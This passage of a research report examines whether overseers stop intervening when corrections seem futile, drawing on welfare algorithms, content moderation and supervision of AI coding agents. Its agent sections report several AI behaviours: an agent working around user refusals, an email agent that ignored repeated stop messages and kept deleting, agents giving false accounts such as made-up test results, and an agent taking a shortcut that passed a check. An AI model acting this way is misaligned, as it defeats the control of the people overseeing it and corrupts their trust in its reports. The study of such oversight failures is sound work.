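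Workers could overrule the score without having to persuade anyone outside the office. Their supervisors must have agreed fairly often, since workers could not otherwise have turned down a third of the labelled cases. Workers therefore had regular evidence that disagreeing with the score was worthwhile. But the study includes no interviews about what they believed, so it can't show that this evidence was why they kept disagreeing.

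### Discretion and the cost of disagreeing

Both groups could formally disagree with an algorithm, but they had different amounts of power and different things to lose.

| | Case managers at naviHealth, according to Ross and Herman | Call screeners in Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| How they disagreed | Asked a company doctor for more days | Decided themselves, with a supervisor's approval for cases with the mandatory label |
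| Whether it worked | The doctor refused most requests | The decision took effect |
| What it could cost them | A missed target, questions from managers, possibly their job | The effort of getting approval |
| What it could cost the employer | Payment for a longer stay | Little, since the county investigated about the same number of families either way |
| What else they knew | The patient's condition and medical notes | The call and the family's records |

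The comparison between the county and naviHealth only weakly supports the idea that workers keep intervening when it is effective and safe, and give up when it is ineffective and dangerous. The two jobs differ in nearly every respect, including who profits from the decision. The evidence also differs, with thousands of recorded decisions from the county but only documents and a few interviews from naviHealth. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention no penalties for screeners who overruled the score, but they did not study discipline, so there may have been some.

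Workers still intervened when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a small obstacle need not stop people from intervening. The approval may even have made disagreement safer, since a worker whose decision turned out badly could point to a supervisor who had agreed. At naviHealth, being questioned by a supervisor was reportedly a sign that the employee had done something wrong. The same rule requiring a second signature could therefore encourage overrides in one office and discourage them in another. Numerical targets for agreement seem less likely to reassure workers. Content moderators work under similar targets for accuracy.

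None of these workplaces randomly assigned people to jobs where intervening did or didn't work. The fault in the Allegheny tool came closest to an experiment because it changed some scores without the workers' knowledge, but it affected whether the algorithm was right, not whether overruling it had any effect. A fault that silently discarded some workers' decisions and kept others' would be a better test of futility. Nobody could justify creating one in a child-abuse hotline, but an organisation that has already had one by accident could check its logs to see whether the affected workers went on to overrule the system less often than their colleagues, and whether they overruled it more after the repair.

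## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules. Users report some of these posts, but software flags many others, so moderators spend much of their time confirming or rejecting automated judgements, as other AI overseers do. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) cites an industry estimate that more than 100,000 people work in moderation and related safety jobs. A moderator's decision goes through many stages before it affects a post or an account, and it can fail at almost every one.

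### From flag to enforcement

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a typical moderation process. It draws on discussions with six companies, including those that run Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

When a user uploads a post, software compares it with a database of known prohibited material and blocks it if it matches. Other posts usually go online within seconds. A classifier, which is an AI program, then estimates how likely each post is to break a rule and flags suspicious ones. Users can also report posts. If the classifier's estimate is high enough, the platform may remove the post automatically. Otherwise the post joins a queue for human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sorts its queue by how likely a violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. A moderator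 then removes the post, leaves it up, or passes a difficult case to someone more senior. Users can normally appeal a removal.

Employers also audit moderators' work. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes volume and accuracy requirements and a low tolerance for mistakes.

| Stage | How a moderator's decision can fail |
|---|---|
| Matching | Software keeps removing copies of an image that moderators have restored |
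| Queue | The decision comes after most people have already seen the post |
| Escalation | A more senior team reverses the decision |
| Extra review | A post that breaks the rules stays up while other staff check it again |
| Quality audit | An auditor marks the decision as wrong, and may reverse it |
| Appeal | Another moderator, or an AI system, reverses the decision |
| Enforcement | The platform records the decision but does not carry it out |

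Some of these reversals are desirable, since appeals exist to correct moderators' mistakes. But moderators who never hear why a decision changed can't tell whether they were wrong or were ignored.

Meta wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a person to a bank of prohibited material, and its software automatically removed copies, including one that had been online for 16 months. According to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. The successful appeals restored individual posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the removals continued. A moderator who handled these appeals could have seen every correction succeed and the same cartoon keep coming back. Meta later began testing a tool that uses patterns in appeals to find the cause of repeated mistakes, according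 to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

Senior staff can also overrule a moderator directly. In January 2022, Meta's escalation team removed a song by the London rapper Chinx (OS) from Instagram at the request of the Metropolitan Police. He appealed, and a moderator outside that team restored it. Euronews (2022) reported that the police then repeated their request and Meta took the song down again. The police may have given the escalation team information that the moderator didn't have, so the reversal may have been reasonable, but the Oversight Board later overturned the removal. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* describes a route of appeal that the company developed in 2023 in response to the case.

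A correct decision can also come too late to do much good. Meta's cross-check programme gave extra review to posts by certain users, such as government leaders and business partners. The Oversight Board found that posts Meta had already identified as breaking its rules stayed up during this review, which took more than five days on average. By then a popular post may have reached most of its audience.

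### Discord's cleared accounts

The most complete known failure of this kind happened at the last stage, enforcement. Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, uses software to compare uploaded images with known harmful material, including child sexual abuse images. Similar-looking images can trigger a false match, so Discord intended to pause a user's uploads while a staff member checked the image, and to ban the account only if the match was real.

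In July 2026, Discord admitted that a bug had been banning accounts instead of pausing uploads. The bug also stopped the bans from lifting automatically after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", according to the company, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. It affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and about 200 more over the following weekend. Many of those 200 had posted pictures containing grids, such as chessboards. Dellinger's (2026) *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* describes one user who reported being permanently suspended for child abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

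For the accounts the bug affected, clearing the user had a contingency of zero, because the account would have stayed banned whether the moderator found the image harmless or harmful. Discord has not said how many other flagged accounts it handled correctly in the same months, so the figure doesn't apply to its moderators' work as a whole.

The incident shows that human decisions had no effect, but not that the moderators knew this or gave up. Discord says they were still reviewing and clearing accounts, as one would expect if their screens showed each case as resolved. In that case, they would have had an illusion of control. If some moderators found out before the repair, Discord's logs could show whether they then reviewed less carefully.

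Discord wrongly banned an average of more than 100 accounts a day for about two months before it announced the problem. Dellinger reports that the bans on the last weekend of that period got the company's attention. Discord said it should have noticed sooner and that it had unbanned everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* mentions a note by other users on X disputing that everyone had been unbanned.

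The Windows Central article also says it is hard to imagine a person looking at a Minecraft inventory and deciding it deserved a ban. If Discord's account is right, the moderators had decided it did not. The banned users could not tell whether a moderator's decision had been lost, the moderator had been careless, or there had been no moderator.

### Fifteen to twenty seconds per item

Studies of moderators at work offer more evidence about why people let errors pass, but most of it concerns time pressure. For *To let content be or not be* (*New Media & Society*, 2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India and watched some of them work by screen-sharing. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that the moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each. In that time they had to apply long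 and frequently changing guidelines with at least 95% accuracy.

Moderators responded by choosing whatever was quickest. On one platform, removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while de-ranking a post, which makes it less visible, took four. A 28-year-old moderator told the researchers that she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". She skipped the posts that needed it, so they often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them, according to *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to delete problematic posts because this was faster than de-ranking them.

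Moderators could have done all of this without believing that intervening is futile. De-ranking presumably worked, but it took twice as many steps. If moderators began to use it once the platform had cut it to two steps, time would explain why they had skipped it before. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend standardising the number of steps for this reason. If moderators still skipped it, an assessor would have better grounds to ask whether they thought it made any difference.

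The moderators also followed software closely, without necessarily trusting it. A supervisor told one of them to make sure that no words highlighted in yellow remained on a user's profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering whether they were jokes or insults. Her activity log would show near-perfect agreement with the software, and an assessor could easily mistake her compliance with the supervisor's instruction for automation complacency.

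Job insecurity probably kept some of these moderators quiet. A message in one freelancer's work group told people who couldn't meet their targets that they could leave. Many of the moderators were new graduates who hoped for a career in the digital industry, and Chatterjee thinks they are unlikely to complain about their conditions while jobs in India are scarce. They might also have expected complaints to achieve nothing, but their silence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

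Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but the pressure seems widespread. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, describes quality and quantity targets and decisions made within seconds. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds per case, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

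### When the more accurate moderator fails

An employer needs an official answer, such as an auditor's verdict, to score the accuracy of each decision. The official answer will sometimes be wrong, and a moderator who notices the error and decides correctly can lose points.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 decisions by each of two moderators, and the official answer is wrong in 40 of each moderator's cases. Both moderators make 30 careless mistakes among the other 960. The first uses her own judgement and gets those 40 right, so she disagrees with the official answer 70 times but is wrong only 30 times. The second has learned what auditors expect and gives the official answer in all 40, so he disagrees with it 30 times but is wrong 70 times.

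| | Official accuracy score | Decisions that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator who uses her own judgement | 93% | 97% |
| Moderator who gives the expected answer | 97% | 93% |

With a target of 95%, the more accurate moderator fails and the less accurate one passes. Failing can lead to a pay cut, which Altiorem lists among the punishments in Colombia and Kenya.

A target like this penalizes dissent, but it makes dissent futile only under some conditions. If the auditor's verdict replaces the moderator's, her dissent lowers her score without changing the outcome. If the audit affects only the score, her decision stands but her score still falls, much as naviHealth's case managers missed their targets when they succeeded in extending a patient's care. She may also hope that her disagreement will get a bad rule changed. That change depends on whether anyone looks for cases where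 good moderators keep disagreeing with the official answer, or simply counts them as errors.

Employers have reasons to score agreement. Users can fairly expect two moderators to treat the same post alike, and a moderator's personal reading of a rule may well be worse than the official one. Audits also catch moderators who aren't paying attention. The main problem is that a single percentage counts carelessness and well-founded disagreement as the same thing. None of the studies described here compared moderators who had agreement targets with moderators who didn't, so they can't show how much disagreement the targets suppress.

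### Corrections that might cost a job

In 2025, Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators about the AI tools that their employers had given them. All but one said that the tools made their work harder, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, which reprinted the article. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues didn't even look at them. These moderators ignored suggestions that they thought were usually wrong, as people do with false alarms. They did not think that disagreeing was pointless. (The 80% is one person's estimate for a 2025 tool, and current ones may be much better.)

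A moderator of TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, whom the article calls Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70%. He corrected the mistakes and added detailed labels, which took time from more urgent problems. His bosses had not said how they used the corrections, but he believed they were training the system to replace him. Another moderator, Peter, had reported slurs that the software missed. When he later saw it begin to catch some of them, he concluded that his employer would soon no longer need him.

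Both men thought that correcting the system worked and feared the result, which is almost the opposite of perceived futility. Kevin kept correcting it, though he planned to leave within the year because the work was making him depressed. If other moderators in his position decided to stop, corrections would fall just as they would if the moderators thought correcting was useless. Showing them how much their corrections improved the AI could then make the problem worse by confirming their fear.

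Moderators could also correct the software effectively and still not welcome the task. Michael Nkoko, who had worked for a Meta contractor, said the AI took down posts for reasons that made no sense. Users appealed, and the appeals created more work for him while his daily quota stayed in place. Meta replied that mistakes make up a small share of the content it removes.

With only 13 interviewees, who may be more dissatisfied than most, the article can't show how many moderators feel this way.

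### Distress, surveillance and unanswered complaints

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries about their mental health and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 78 had worked on TikTok and 49 on Meta's platforms. They averaged 21.9 on a standard questionnaire where scores above 20 indicate moderate to severe distress. The general population averages 9.9, and moderators in another survey, mostly outside Africa, averaged 10.7. Over half of the African moderators had at least moderate to severe distress, and the share was 78% among those who had worked for Meta.

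The researchers recruited people through online groups for moderators, which may attract the most aggrieved. They also left out Meta's current moderators, for fear of exposing them to scrutiny by their employer. But a survey of only current staff would probably have understated the problem, because former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones.

These moderators' working conditions resemble the laboratory experiments on learned helplessness more closely than those of any other overseers considered so far. About two thirds saw distressing material several times a day, and earlier reports describe African moderators who could not skip a post, however graphic. If prolonged distress can produce passivity by itself, as the later experiments on rats suggest, a moderator could become passive even if every decision took effect. The survey can't show whether this happens, because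 it did not measure passivity or missed violations.

The interviews include strong statements of futility, but these concern working conditions. Badru (a pseudonym), a TikTok moderator employed by a contractor, described reporting problems to the platform's representatives. "Nothing will happen," he said. "The next day, nothing. Everything is the same." Another moderator's therapist had passed his concerns to her superiors and was still waiting for an answer. He said that most people didn't want to attend the company's therapy sessions because the sessions were of no use. Many also feared that therapists would tell managers what they said, so even here futility was not the only reason for staying away.

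Blackwell, citing earlier research, describes technology workers in general as demoralised by problems they lack the power to solve. This and Badru's account make it plausible that some moderators feel the same about their decisions on posts. Neither is evidence that moderators let a harmful post through because they expected its removal to fail.

More than 150 of the African moderators formed a union, and some sued the platforms and contractors. These actions went beyond resignation and fit Bandura's prediction of protest. One former Meta moderator said that employers had blacklisted him after he took legal action.

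Some measures meant to keep moderators working also make it harder to know whether they are overseeing anything. Employers tracked what share of the time each moderator was using the system. When a moderator named Bogale had finished the videos available that hour, he opened an empty queue and kept refreshing it so his figures wouldn't drop. A manager could mistake this for steady attention. Accuracy scores also discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. One said a tool for greying out parts of disturbing images would make her miss violations and lower her accuracy.

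### A team that made the rules

Outsourced moderators rarely write the rules they apply. *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, by Roberts, Wood and Eadon, describes a team that wrote its own. In 2020, the researchers interviewed 19 people who worked directly for a medium-sized American platform, which they call FanBase. Its moderators had to handle 500 tickets a week, about a third of what the moderators in India received in one shift. They could opt out of certain kinds of content, and they routinely asked each other for second opinions.

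They could also argue about policy. When false claims about the 2020 US election began to spread in some chat rooms, the team debated for an hour or two whether to punish individual users or whole rooms, and whether their own left-leaning politics were affecting their judgement. They reached no clear conclusion, but warned some users. One employee said that the moderation team, not FanBase as a company, made the rules.

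These moderators had reason to think that objecting to a rule could change it, and they said they felt respected. Roberts and colleagues still found that the work was extremely taxing for them, so having influence did not remove the distress. The study doesn't compare how often moderators at FanBase and elsewhere challenged bad decisions. Even if FanBase moderators did so more often, the reason could be their lighter workload, their job security or the chance to ask a colleague.

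### Users who report posts and appeal

Users also try to correct moderation systems by reporting harmful posts and appealing the removal of their own, sometimes without effect. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn) reports that hateful and false posts about Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor murdered in 2021, stayed on Facebook despite several reports from users. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (EFF, 2026) relays complaints from researchers in Arabic-speaking countries that platforms still remove too much and that ways of getting a mistake corrected have almost collapsed.

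Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that when Meta bans people by mistake, another AI system often handles their appeals. Appealing may well feel futile, but whether it is futile depends on how often appeals succeed. An AI system that restored most wrongly banned accounts within an hour would give users more control than a human who restored few of them after a month.

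A report can also make no difference because the platform would have found the post anyway. In early 2023, automated systems were the first to detect 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed, according to figures Ofcom cites. If a classifier has already flagged a video, a user's report is redundant, but that doesn't show the user is powerless. Other reports may work without the user knowing, for instance if the platform responds by showing the post to fewer people. Users who see the post still online could then wrongly conclude that nobody had read their report.

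These cases show why users might stop reporting, but not how many do. A regulator could find out by asking people why they didn't report a harmful post they had seen. The survey would have to separate those who expected nothing to happen from those who couldn't find the report button, feared retaliation or didn't think it was their job.

Volunteer moderators, who enforce the rules of individual communities on platforms such as Reddit, would be especially useful to survey. They have no wage to lose and no employer's accuracy target to meet, so job insecurity could not explain why they stopped enforcing a rule or quit. They might still have left because they were tired or other users were abusing them, so a survey would need to ask whether they had first reported problems to the platform and what happened when they did.

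## Evidence from people supervising AI agents

Supervisors of AI agents judge what software is doing or is about to do, whereas content moderators mostly judge posts that people have already written. An agent is an AI program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or deleting emails. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, because the companies that make them can count every approval, refusal and interruption. Interviews and incident reports matter too, because the counts show what users did but not what they believed.

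### What a permission prompt asks

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes how a coding agent works. A language model proposes an action, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. Before some actions, the harness pauses and shows the user a permission prompt, which displays the command and asks whether to run it.

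The user can approve or refuse the command. Many harnesses also let the user approve it with "don't ask again", so similar commands run without a prompt in future. Users can switch the prompts off altogether, which some call "YOLO mode". They can also interrupt the agent, type a new instruction or end the session.

Refusing a prompt blocks one command but does not end the task. The agent normally looks for another way to finish, and users often want it to, for example when it can do the job without opening a private file.

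Prompts show the text of a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. An overseer can therefore read every word of a prompt, have full power to refuse, and still let something harmful through. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseer has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

### A 3% refusal rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex, but the 97% rate alone can't show this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. If the company counted the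 same way both times, refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People who do this have stopped overseeing individual commands, but not necessarily because they believe refusing is futile. They may want to save the time it takes to answer hundreds of prompts, even if they think every answer matters.

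The gap between plans and prompts might be more relevant to futility, because it fits the idea that people engage where their input shapes the result. A user who rejects a plan can ask for a different one and see what the objection changed, while a user who refuses a command may only see the agent try something else.

But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves 16 decisions and users object to each one independently 3% of the time, as they do with commands, they will accept all 16 decisions in about 61% of plans (0.97¹⁶) and reject the other 39%. This could explain the whole gap, even if users paid no more attention to plans than to commands. Plans are also easier to read than commands, and users see fewer of them. To separate these explanations, a company could put the same flaw in a plan for some users and in a command for others, and compare how many object.

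### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also ran a trial with planted errors, which avoids the problem of not knowing how many real prompts deserved a refusal. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

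Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers had no reason to think a refusal would fail, since refusing a prompt normally stops the command and nothing in the study suggested otherwise. The trial therefore shows that people can miss most dangerous commands, and miss more after many prompts, without experiencing failed corrections. Theories of the vigilance decrement offer several explanations for this that don't involve futility.

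The fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers, because each saw only one planted command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command at any point. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert the command. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether testers who saw the planted command later were worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse. Some may never have known that the command was dangerous. The vendor could have found out by showing it to them again afterwards and asking them privately whether they thought it was dangerous.

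The testers also had little at stake, since they were not protecting their own files. In the effort model, a careful check is worth making only if the overseer values the result, so developers might catch more in a project they cared about. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

Anthropic published the trial to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in finding that people do badly, and it controlled the test they faced. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by another researcher, Yan, with a similar result. In that experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

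### Experienced users interrupt more often

If using an agent taught people that correcting it was futile, experienced users should correct it less than beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough test, using Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked before each action by default.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
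|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5%, among users with around 10 sessions | Around 9% |

(A turn is a stretch of work that begins when the agent starts and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

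Experienced users stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action in advance to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate almost doubled but even experienced users interrupted only 9% of turns.

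This is the best evidence against the idea that using coding agents generally leads people to give up on intervening. When a user interrupts, the agent visibly stops at once. But not every interruption is a correction. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had received enough help to continue alone. If the mix was the same for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100.

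Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to test and review. The comparison may also leave out the people who found the agent least responsive. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was using Claude Code several times a day. Anyone who concluded that the agent ignored corrections would probably have stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions, as Bandura predicted for confident people who have a better alternative.

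Among Anthropic's staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so the simplest explanation is that they had less to correct, rather than that they lost interest in correcting it.

### "I stopped caring"

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their habits when using AI agents. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

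One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones. "So after that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. The requests had become familiar and seemed harmless, which fits approval fatigue or complacency better than a belief that refusing would change nothing. Another found clicking every ten seconds so tiring that the agent no longer seemed faster than doing the work by hand. A third had three hours to deliver something and said they generated the code without reading it. Several relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do limited damage.

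None of these people described refusing as useless. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, which they would have little reason to do if they expected it to have no effect. Most did not trust agents blindly either, as 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. The participants were volunteers, many of them from the researchers' own contacts and online communities, so they may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

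About three quarters of people also said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A low overall refusal rate can therefore be consistent with sensible oversight, in which people quickly approve requests to read a file and study requests to delete one. However, the trial's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so people may be less careful than they report.

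### Refusals that settled nothing

One practitioner did have reason to think that refusing was futile. While fixing a bug with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, the practitioner refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner concluded that it had found a way around the refusals and called this "pretty bizarre".

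The agent may not have broken any rule. Salerno and colleagues point out that a refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and that the prompt doesn't let the user specify which. A user who refuses a request to open a password file may accept a solution that doesn't need the password, or may want the agent to drop the idea entirely. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent's new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set.

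The ambiguity affects how much a refusal achieves. Suppose a user refuses 100 commands that would each delete a file the user wants to keep. The harness blocks all 100, but the agent then deletes 30 of the files by other means. If approving a command would always have deleted the file, refusing lowers the chance of deletion from 1 to 0.30, a contingency of 0.70, even though every refusal blocked its command. The user would be wrong to conclude that refusing is pointless, but could no longer assume that a refusal is enough to protect a file.

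This practitioner doesn't seem to have given up. They described reading and approving each request by hand as exhausting, were cautious about deletions, and preferred to make necessary ones themselves. Doing the risky step by hand is a way to regain control when refusing a request doesn't reliably stop the agent, but it also means doing more of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

### Instructions that disappeared

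Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them someone had suffered harm, while the others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. A report can appear under more than one cause.

| Cause | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| The model didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| A technical safeguard failed | 147 |
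| The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The 56 reports of disregarded instructions are the most relevant to futility. In 38 of them, the model had the instruction and ignored it. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory. This happens when a session grows too long and the harness compresses the earlier conversation, which can delete what the user said at the start.

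A user may find the second kind more confusing. The agent follows an instruction for an hour, stops without warning, and follows it again when the user repeats it. Instructions work quite well until the session reaches a certain length, but a user who doesn't know about compression could reasonably conclude that they work at random. Users who know about it can repeat important instructions, while others may repeat them angrily for a while and then stop.

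The technical safeguards often failed because they applied to a particular tool or command, and the agent could get the same result with a different one. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, therefore distinguishes the limit a user stated from the limit the code enforced. A user who has stated a limit may believe it is in force when no code enforces it, and this illusion of control lasts until the agent crosses the limit.

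Interventions after the event often came too late. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, the loss was permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on in 68% of cases as if nothing had happened, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results.

The reports can't show how often instructions fail, because people publish the failures and not the many sessions in which the agent followed instructions. They also don't show that failures made anybody stop giving instructions. Zhong and colleagues say that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything, but the reason they give is the burden of answering hundreds of prompts. A user who switches off the prompts for that reason may still expect the agent to obey a refusal.

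Agents also repeat mistakes within a session. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real users' conversations with coding agents. In one, the user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. In another, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. Both users kept correcting the agent, but this is weak evidence about users in general, because someone who silently gave up would leave no correction to collect.

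An agent does not necessarily remember one session in the next, so developers write lasting corrections into rule files, which the agent reads each time it starts. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) follows such rules in one software project that three agent tools edited every day. It logs 118 failures with their fixes and examines which failures came back. A log like this can measure whether corrections last, which approval rates do not capture. If the developer also recorded when they gave up adding rules, the log could show whether recurring failures had discouraged them.

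### Four messages to an agent deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

Yue posted a screenshot of the conversation, which Willison (2026), a software developer, describes on his blog. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and, in her words, "had to RUN" to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to terminate it there.

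Yue explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger compression, which made the agent lose her original instruction. That explains why it started deleting without permission, but not why three new messages failed to stop it.

For those three minutes, typing "stop" was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Shutting down the program was a real option, but only for someone who could reach the computer. When her messages failed, Yue kept trying, first with stronger wording and then with a different kind of intervention, as Bandura would expect of someone confident in her own ability. A user who didn't know how to shut down the program, or who was on a train, might have looked helpless as the inbox emptied simply because nothing they could do would have worked.

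This is one person's account of one evening, and the database entry relies on a single news report. It shows that stop messages can fail, but not that they usually do. It also can't show how repeated failures affect people, because Yue had good reason to stop using the agent before another failure.

### Errors that a stop button could not help with

Some overseers have enough power to intervene but can't use it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within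 the permitted margin and the agent passed.

The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. They could have rejected the work at any time, but nothing in the result gave them a reason to. In another task, the lead researcher worried about an off-by-one error that would attach every label to the wrong video frame but leave the graph looking plausible.

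Passi and Singh conclude that intervening depends on knowing the system, seeing what it does and having control over it. They think the builders of the agents they observed tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect to help people understand the system or see what it is doing. The information often exists, but in an unusable form. In a separate study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, which is a lot to read to check one answer.

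An overseer in this position has seen nothing to correct, so making corrections last longer would not help. This overseer could easily be mistaken for one who has given up, because both approve work without objection. The scientists in the laboratory were unusual overseers because the purpose of their project was to find the agents' mistakes. Other users would have less time and less reason to check how an agent reached a correct answer.

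Passi and Singh also describe how overseers can act before the agent starts, by specifying the method in detail. The scientists in the laboratory debated how much to specify. When the instructions had too little detail, the agent made its own assumptions about the method, but when they had too much, the scientists were doing the thinking themselves, and a success would prove little about the agent. Writing detailed instructions also takes time, which an ordinary user may not find worthwhile if the agent follows them unreliably.

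### The case for helpless users

Victor Yocco, a user experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, argues in *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (UXmatters, 2026) that people who use business software learn to give up on changing what it does. They correct a recommendation and see the same one the next time, report an error and hear nothing, or want the system to follow different priorities and find no setting for that. Yocco writes that after the system ignores three or four corrections, a user reasonably concludes that it doesn't learn from them and stops making them.

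The essay describes perceived futility in people who use AI and distinguishes it from trust. Yocco quotes users saying things like "There is no point in trying to change it." When asked what they would change about the AI, some paused and said they no longer thought about it that way. These accounts are more direct evidence of the belief that intervening is futile than anything in the approval data, the survey or the incident reports.

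Yocco's evidence is thin, though. He does not say how many people he interviewed, which products they used or how many had given up, and he has no comparison group of users whose corrections lasted. His warning signs, such as an override rate that falls while the AI's accuracy stays the same, could also come from complacency or fatigue. Someone who says "I let it do its thing" could be resigned or satisfied. Yocco says that satisfied users still configure the software and give feedback, but many people never open the settings of software they like.

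Learned helplessness is probably also the wrong name for what he describes. His users are right that the system discards their corrections, just as the dogs in the hammock were right that they couldn't stop the shocks, and he reports no users who stayed passive once the software began to respond. The essay also relies on the original theory, which Maier and Seligman later reversed. Under their revised theory, an ignored price correction would seldom be distressing enough to cause passivity.

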